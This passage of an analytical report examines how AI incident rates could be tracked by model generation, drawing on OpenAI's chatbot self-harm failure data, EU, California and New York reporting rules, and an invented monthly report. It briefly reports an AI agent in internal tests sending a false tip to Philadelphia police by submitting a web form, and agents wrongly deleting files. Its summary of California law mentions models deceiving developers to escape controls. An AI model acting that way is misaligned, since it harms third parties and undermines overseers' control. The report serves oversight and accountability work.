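According to *Indien* (2026), an article on the German aviation website aero.de, there was still no full report more than a year after the crash, though India had moved away from the theory that the fuel switches malfunctioned. Under Airbus's rules, the crash will enter the record if investigators find an operational cause, but will stay out permanently if they find sabotage or suicide.

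The rule is reasonable for comparing designs, since deliberate acts have little to do with an aircraft's design. But it favours recent generations, because new cases are the most likely to be unresolved. An AI developer that waited for a confirmed cause before counting an incident would give its newest model the same advantage. Publishing the rate both with and without unresolved cases avoids the problem.

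### Chatbots and self-harm, model by model

No AI record comes close to aviation's. The nearest equivalent for a serious harm is the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues of how many American chatbot conversations about self-harm went wrong. They published yearly totals, but they built these from a separate failure rate for each of ChatGPT's default models. If the number of users grew in a straight line during 2025, between the figures they use for January and December, their totals divide like this:

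| Period | ChatGPT's default model | Conversations (millions) | Undesired responses | Conversations with an undesired response (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Mainly GPT-4o | 4.0 | 60% | 2.4 |
| January to July 2025 | GPT-4o | 5.3 | 60% | 3.2 |
| August and September 2025 | GPT-5, August version | 2.4 | 20% | 0.5 |
| October to December 2025 | GPT-5, October version | 4.3 | 8% | 0.3 |
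| All of 2025 | – | 12.0 | 33% | 4.0 |

GPT-4o handled less than half of the conversations in 2025 but accounted for about four fifths of those that went wrong.

The split also changes the interpretation of the yearly totals, which suggest that the problem was still growing in 2025. The monthly number of conversations that went wrong reached about 630,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 120,000 in December, below the 2024 average of 200,000 a month. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a single period.

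This result depends on several assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues assume everyone switched to each new default model immediately, although paying users could go back to GPT-4o within days of GPT-5's launch. They also apply GPT-4o's failure rate to the first months of 2024, before that model was released, because they found no earlier data.

Another assumption is that all other chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT and improved on the same dates. ChatGPT's share of use fell to about 60% by the end of 2025, so roughly 40% of the estimated conversations took place on products with no failure data. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, by May 2026.

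Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated the number of conversations from OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. They applied this percentage to every month of both years. If distressed people turned to chatbots more often over time, exposure grew faster than estimated.

### Tests against real traffic

The failure rates come from OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI tested its models on conversations chosen as likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-4o's true failure rate was therefore probably well below 60%, and the estimated totals are probably too high.

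The comparison between models would survive this if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor. The post makes it possible to check, because OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of undesired responses fell in real use. In its automated tests, the October version of GPT-5 replaced the August version with these results:

| Topic | Failures in tests, August version | Failures in tests, October version | Fall in tests | Fall in real traffic | Fall from GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
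|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

For self-harm, the tests and the traffic agree well. Mengesha and colleagues assume a 60% drop, from 20% to 8%, so this step in their estimate is fairly well supported. For psychosis and mania, the tests exaggerate the improvement. They suggest that about one failure in nine remained, while the traffic suggests about one in three.

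One likely reason is that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which compares the same two versions. The addendum calls the tests "production benchmarks", a name that could mislead readers because OpenAI's *GPT-5* describes the conversations in them as representative of real use.

The addendum also shows that the October version scored worse on some measures. Its failure rate on extremist content rose from 6.7% to 7.5%, and its hallucination rate on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. Such small changes may be due to chance, but a single overall score would have hidden them.

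The size of the fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is less certain. Mengesha and colleagues assume that undesired responses fell by 87%, from 60% with GPT-4o to 8% with the October version of GPT-5. Clinicians who read both models' answers to difficult conversations found a fall of only 52%. If that comparison holds and GPT-4o's 60% is right, the October version's rate would be 29%. The clinicians agreed with each other in 71–77% of cases, so their judgement is imperfect too.

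The effect of changing one assumption at a time is considerable:

| Assumption | Undesired responses, October to December | Undesired responses, all of 2025 | Conversations that went wrong in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 8% | 33% | 120,000 |
| A tenth of conversations stay on GPT-4o after July | 13% | 36% | 200,000 |
| Products other than ChatGPT (40% of use) don't improve | 29% | 44% | 440,000 |
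| Both versions of GPT-5 are only 52% better than GPT-4o | 29% | 43% | 440,000 |

In all four rows, fewer conversations go wrong in December than the 630,000 in July, so the direction of the change between models is fairly robust. Whether the monthly number ended 2025 below its 2024 average depends on the assumptions, and in two of the rows it was more than twice that average.

The figures from real traffic deserve more weight than the tests, but they also have limitations. OpenAI gives only the percentage by which failures fell, not the number of failures, so nobody outside the company can calculate a rate per million conversations. It also introduced other safeguards at around the same time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so the 65% fall reflects changes to the system's configuration and not only to the model's weights. OpenAI says its definitions will evolve and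 that future measurements may not be comparable with these.

### Other comparisons on real use

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published actual failure rates for a less serious problem, false statements. The comparison used ChatGPT traffic with web browsing switched on. GPT-5 came in a fast version, which succeeded GPT-4o, and a reasoning version, which succeeded o3.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
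|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

Both new models did better than their predecessors, but the size of the improvement depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. The fast version of GPT-5 made 26% fewer errors per claim than GPT-4o, while the share of its responses with a major error was 44% lower. Part of the second improvement comes from making fewer claims per response, which the table implies fell from about 7.8 to about 6.5.

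Since then OpenAI has used its customers' conversations to compare models before release. For the *GPT-5.5* system card, it took recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking and removed identifying details. GPT-5.5 then wrote a new last answer for each, and an automated system labelled the results. This is a same-day test with realistic material, and the user's messages still make sense because only the last answer changes. But it will miss problems that build up over a long conversation, because the older model wrote all the earlier answers. If a new model gradually encouraged a user's delusions, the test would capture only the first step.

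This method can produce figures that closely resemble incident rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* uses conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate that 99.9534% of the newer model's outputs would comply with the company's harassment policy, which leaves 466 violations per million. The estimate excludes the effect of OpenAI's additional safeguards, so users should see fewer violations.

Failures this common are much easier to compare than rare accidents. By the formula for comparing two rates, about 100,000 outputs from each model would be enough to detect a halving from 466 to 233 per million, while detecting a fall to 400 would take about 1.6 million. A policy violation isn't necessarily harmful, though, and many of these outputs may have upset nobody.

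OpenAI researchers have also checked such forecasts against what happened after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* plots their forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour per 100,000 turns of conversation. The researchers tested the method on four models and repeated the measurement on real traffic once each model was in use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. That second measurement is close to an incident rate by generation, with turns of conversation as the exposure.

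Outsiders can try something similar with public data, but with less precision. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that it used WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, to predict how often its models would misbehave in real use. The most common kind of failure was about ten thousand times as frequent as the rarest. For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of about 11. If the forecast was 10 failures per 100,000 turns, the actual rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. Such forecasts can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they are far too imprecise to show that a new model fails half as often as the old one.

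As of December 2026, no AI developer or public body appears to publish incident rates by model generation on a regular basis. OpenAI's comparisons come closest, but they are separate publications with different models, categories and units, and OpenAI chooses which results to release. Airbus also has a stake in its own figures, but competitors such as Boeing can calculate their own rates from the same official accident reports and commercial flight databases. No rival or regulator can repeat OpenAI's count, because OpenAI publishes only totals and comparisons from its users' private conversations.

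## What would a regular report by generation contain, and do current rules require one?

A regular report by generation needs a list of incidents and a monthly statement of how much people used each model. Current AI rules cover almost entirely the incidents. Some already call for the model version and the relevant dates, but none requires a company to report use by generation, so regulators could receive every required report and still be unable to calculate a rate.

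### What to record about each incident

The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police shows what an entry could look like:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Configuration | Web access; instructions did not forbid submitting forms |
| Kind of exposure | Internal test runs, not customer sessions |
| Date it happened | 18 July 2026 |
| Date of detection | 28 September 2026 |
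| Date the developer told the police | 7 October 2026 |
| Date of publication | 9 October 2026 |
| Severity | No known harm; the tip was marked as spam |
| How it came to light | The developer's own review |
| Related incidents | Other cases from the same kind of test |

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template with many of these fields, including the model's version and release date, its autonomy and its connections to other tools. The person reporting marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, so the record can include incidents without exact dates. The template has no field for how the incident came to light. An analyst needs that information to tell whether a rise in reported incidents comes from a worse model or from better monitoring. The paper cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated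 monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Severity is hard to grade consistently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated the harm in ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. Their agreement was only 0.31 on a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a report should record facts such as deaths, injuries and money lost, and grade severity in a few broad categories instead of on a fine scale.

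The tracker uses a language model to classify incidents, and its developers plan to reclassify the whole database with a newer one. An AI company that changes its classifier should also reclassify its earlier incidents, or readers could mistake the effect of the new classifier for a difference between model generations.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also recommends giving investigators activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. It distinguishes between what an incident report should include and what a company should keep for investigators who ask. A report by generation needs only enough detail to assign each incident to a configuration, so private conversations can stay in the company's logs.

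### One month's report

In an invented example, a developer has three models in use. L came out the previous year, M in January and N in May. The report for June appears 30 days after the month ends. For earlier months, it shows the figures as they stood 30 days after each month ended, so that late reports have had the same time to arrive for every month. Corrected totals for earlier months go in a separate table.

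| Generation | Sessions in June (millions) | Incidents | Incidents per million sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 20 | 400 | 20 |
| M | 60 | 360 | 6 |
| N | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| Unassigned | – | 60 | – |
| Fleet | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |

A second table gives the rates by age:

| Incidents per million sessions | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
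| M | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| N | 9 | 9 | – | – | – | – |

The report would read roughly as follows. In June the developer recorded 1,000 incidents in 100 million sessions, or 10 per million. In April, before N came out, the rate was higher, at 12.2 per million, because L was still handling 40 million sessions. The newest model had 9 incidents per million in its second month, compared with 5 for M at the same age. The oldest model handles a fifth of all sessions and causes at least 40% of the incidents. The developer could not assign 60 incidents to any model.

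### Three decisions

The developer should slow N's rollout. M also had 20 million sessions in its second month, February, so N's 180 incidents can be compared directly with M's 100. The 95% interval for the ratio of N's rate to M's is 1.4 to 2.3 if incidents are independent, and about 1.1 to 2.9 if they come in groups of four. If February also had 60 unassigned incidents and all of them were M's, M's rate would have been 8 per million sessions, still below N's 9.

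Because of the age-period-cohort problem, M and N could still be equally safe if rates fell by 0.75 a month as a model aged while outside conditions added 1 a month to every model's rate. Slowing the rollout is a sensible response because the developer can reverse it and it leaves enough users on M for a randomised trial. The developer should set the threshold before launch. For example, it could decide to pause if the new model's rate is more than a quarter above its predecessor's at the same age and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

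L is the bigger problem for now. At M's incident rate, L's 20 million sessions would have produced 120 incidents instead of 400, a reduction of 280. Bringing N down to M's rate would have prevented only 60. The developer should therefore repair L or move its customers to M, although L's users may have riskier jobs, in which case this would prevent fewer than 280 incidents. N matters more for the future, because if it took over all 100 million sessions at its current rate, it would cause 900 incidents a month, compared with 600 for M.

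The report can also show whether a safeguard worked. Suppose that in July the developer adds a step that asks users to confirm before an agent deletes files. The relevant exposure is sessions with permission to delete, which stays the same in both months:

| Generation | Sessions with permission (millions) | Wrongful deletions per million, June | Wrongful deletions per million, July |
|---|---|---|---|
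| L | 2 | 50 | 49 |
| M | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| N | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Fleet | 12 | 21 | 13.3 |

The fleet rate falls by more than a third, but the safeguard does almost nothing for L, perhaps because the developer never connected it to L's older interface. L's steady rate also makes it more likely that the safeguard caused the improvement in M and N, since a general change in users' behaviour would probably have affected L too.

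*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar alarm for regulators. Banks track fraud losses against a baseline and act when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues want authorities to react when the rate, severity or distribution of widespread harms, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, changes abnormally. They write that no AI framework yet does this, and that agreed definitions of harm and continuous monitoring have to come first. The invented example suggests that each generation also needs its own baseline, because an alarm tied to the fleet rate would not have gone off in June, when that rate was falling.

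### What lenders have to publish

American lenders publish figures by origination date partly because rules require it. Regulation AB, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2004, covers securities backed by loans. Issuers must disclose late payments, losses and early repayments for earlier pools of similar loans, or for loans grouped by year of origination, if this information is material to investors. The disclosures generally go back five years. The rule calls this *static pool* information because no new loans join a group, so growth in lending can't dilute the bad loans. In 2014 the SEC also began to require issuers to explain how they calculated the figures and, for many kinds of loans, to include graphs.

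Accounting rules apply the same idea to loans that banks keep. ASU 2016-13, a standard from the Financial Accounting Standards Board, requires publicly traded lenders to break down their outstanding loans by credit quality and year of origination. ASU 2022-02 added the amounts written off, also by year of origination. Readers can divide the write-offs by the outstanding loans to get a rough loss rate for each year's lending. Credit cards and other revolving loans, which are hard to assign to a single year of origination, go in a separate column.

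The accounting rules covered outstanding loans first and added losses later, whereas AI rules have started with failures and do not yet cover the amount of use.

Disclosure alone doesn't prevent bad decisions. The static-pool requirement applied to public offerings starting in 2006, and investors still bought securities backed by that year's subprime mortgages. A report by generation will help only if someone has the authority to act on it and a rule for when to do so.

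### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate serious-incident duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have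 until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). If GPT-4o and GPT-5 both count as models with systemic risk, the duty covered GPT-5 from its launch but won't cover GPT-4o until 2027. The official record could therefore include a new model's incidents but not its predecessor's.

The Commission issued a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. The template's fields follow the voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. Under that code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers commit to naming the model involved and giving the incident's start and end dates. Measure 3.5 also commits them to monitoring models after release. But Mengesha and colleagues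 point out that neither this measure nor Article 72, its counterpart for high-risk systems, specifies how to analyse the data. A provider can therefore comply with both without calculating an incident rate.

For high-risk systems, Article 73 sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for serious disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The Commission's draft template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), is well suited to assigning incidents to generations. It has separate fields for when the incident happened, when it was detected, when the manufacturer realised it was reportable and when it was reported. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it also has fields for software and firmware versions. The final guidance on Article 73 was not yet available in July 2026.

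The start date for these duties is less clear. Articles 72 and 73 fall under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. On one reading, no system can count as high-risk before those dates, so there is nothing to report yet. Digital Policy Alert, however, lists both duties as applicable since August 2026 for some regulated products.

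The amended law will also leave gaps in the record of older systems. It covers a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems meant for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. Regulators may therefore lack incident data on older generations to compare with newer ones, as with general-purpose models.

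The amendment could help by sending most reports to the AI Office instead of national authorities when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it. One body will then see more of that company's incidents. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans under Article 72, with a template, by 2 September 2027. This would be the natural place to ask for use and incidents by generation. The original Act called for a binding template by February 2026, but the new one will be part of guidance.

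### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers only extreme cases. A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk.

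Developers have 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests would probably not qualify, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far from catastrophic. Too few incidents meet this definition to compare generations, even with perfect data on use.

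The law also requires little detail. A report must give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the model version. From 2027 the state will produce an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated.

New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. An earlier version covered incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues, so it will be as unsuitable as California's law for measuring rates.

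### Public databases

Public databases cover far more kinds of incidents but don't record model versions systematically. MIT's tracker sorts incidents in the AI Incident Database by severity, cause, two levels of risk category and legal risk level, but not by version. The database hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every incident. Analysts can sometimes find the version in the underlying news reports.

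Volunteers alone are unlikely to close the gap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the information needed to learn from incidents. Only the developer, or a company hosting the model, has the logs that would fill the gap.

### Would such reports be fair to developers?

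Developers may object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, since competitors could see which products are losing customers. Publishing rates without usage figures wouldn't fully solve this if the rates came with confidence intervals. From a rate of 6 per million sessions with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 6.7, a competitor could estimate that there were about 360 incidents, and therefore about 60 million sessions. Leaving out the interval would hide the usage figures, but readers then couldn't judge whether a difference between rates is due to chance.

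The better compromise is to give a regulator or an independent auditor the full table immediately and publish it later, when the figures are less useful to competitors. The auditor could still announce right away that a new model's rate is clearly higher than its predecessor's. Listed banks publish their loans by year of origination even though they compete with each other. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's small remaining share of ChatGPT users when it announced the model's retirement.

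A developer could also escape a bad record by renaming the model. Each entry should therefore name the model's predecessor and describe what changed, and the report should include a total for the whole family, which renaming a model would not reset. An auditor can compare digital fingerprints of the weights to check whether two names refer to the same model, but even slight retraining changes the fingerprint. European law also creates the opposite incentive, because it covers an old high-risk system only after a significant change, which gives the provider a reason to describe a major update as minor.

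The objection about detection is harder to answer, because a developer that searches thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't. Reporting user complaints and automatic flags separately helps, and comparing the two lists can give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose users report 60 incidents, an automatic scan flags 100, and 40 appear on both lists. Users caught 40% of what the scan found. If they also caught 40% of all incidents, the total is about 150, of which the developer has found 120. The estimate will be too low if obvious incidents are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems probable. Checking a random sample of sessions would avoid this bias but works only for common failures. At 10 incidents per million sessions, a sample of 100,000 would contain one on average.

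Even with these corrections, regulators shouldn't rank companies by self-reported rates. The figures are more useful for comparing generations from one developer, provided the developer looks for incidents equally well in each. Punishing high counts would also discourage reporting. Wei and Heim found that other industries rarely use the same system both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the prospect of fines deters people from reporting.

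Gomez and colleagues argue that developers can see most hazards first but have the least institutional incentive to report them, which supports making reports mandatory rather than relying on goodwill. A reasonable arrangement would penalise hiding incidents or falsifying figures, but not a high count by itself. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is a step in this direction.

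A table of improving rates could also distract readers from growing harm, since the number of incidents can rise while every rate falls. The report should therefore give the number of incidents next to every rate, and the developer should set a limit on the fleet's monthly total as well as each generation's rate. The limit on the total could require slower growth even when the newest model is the safest so far.
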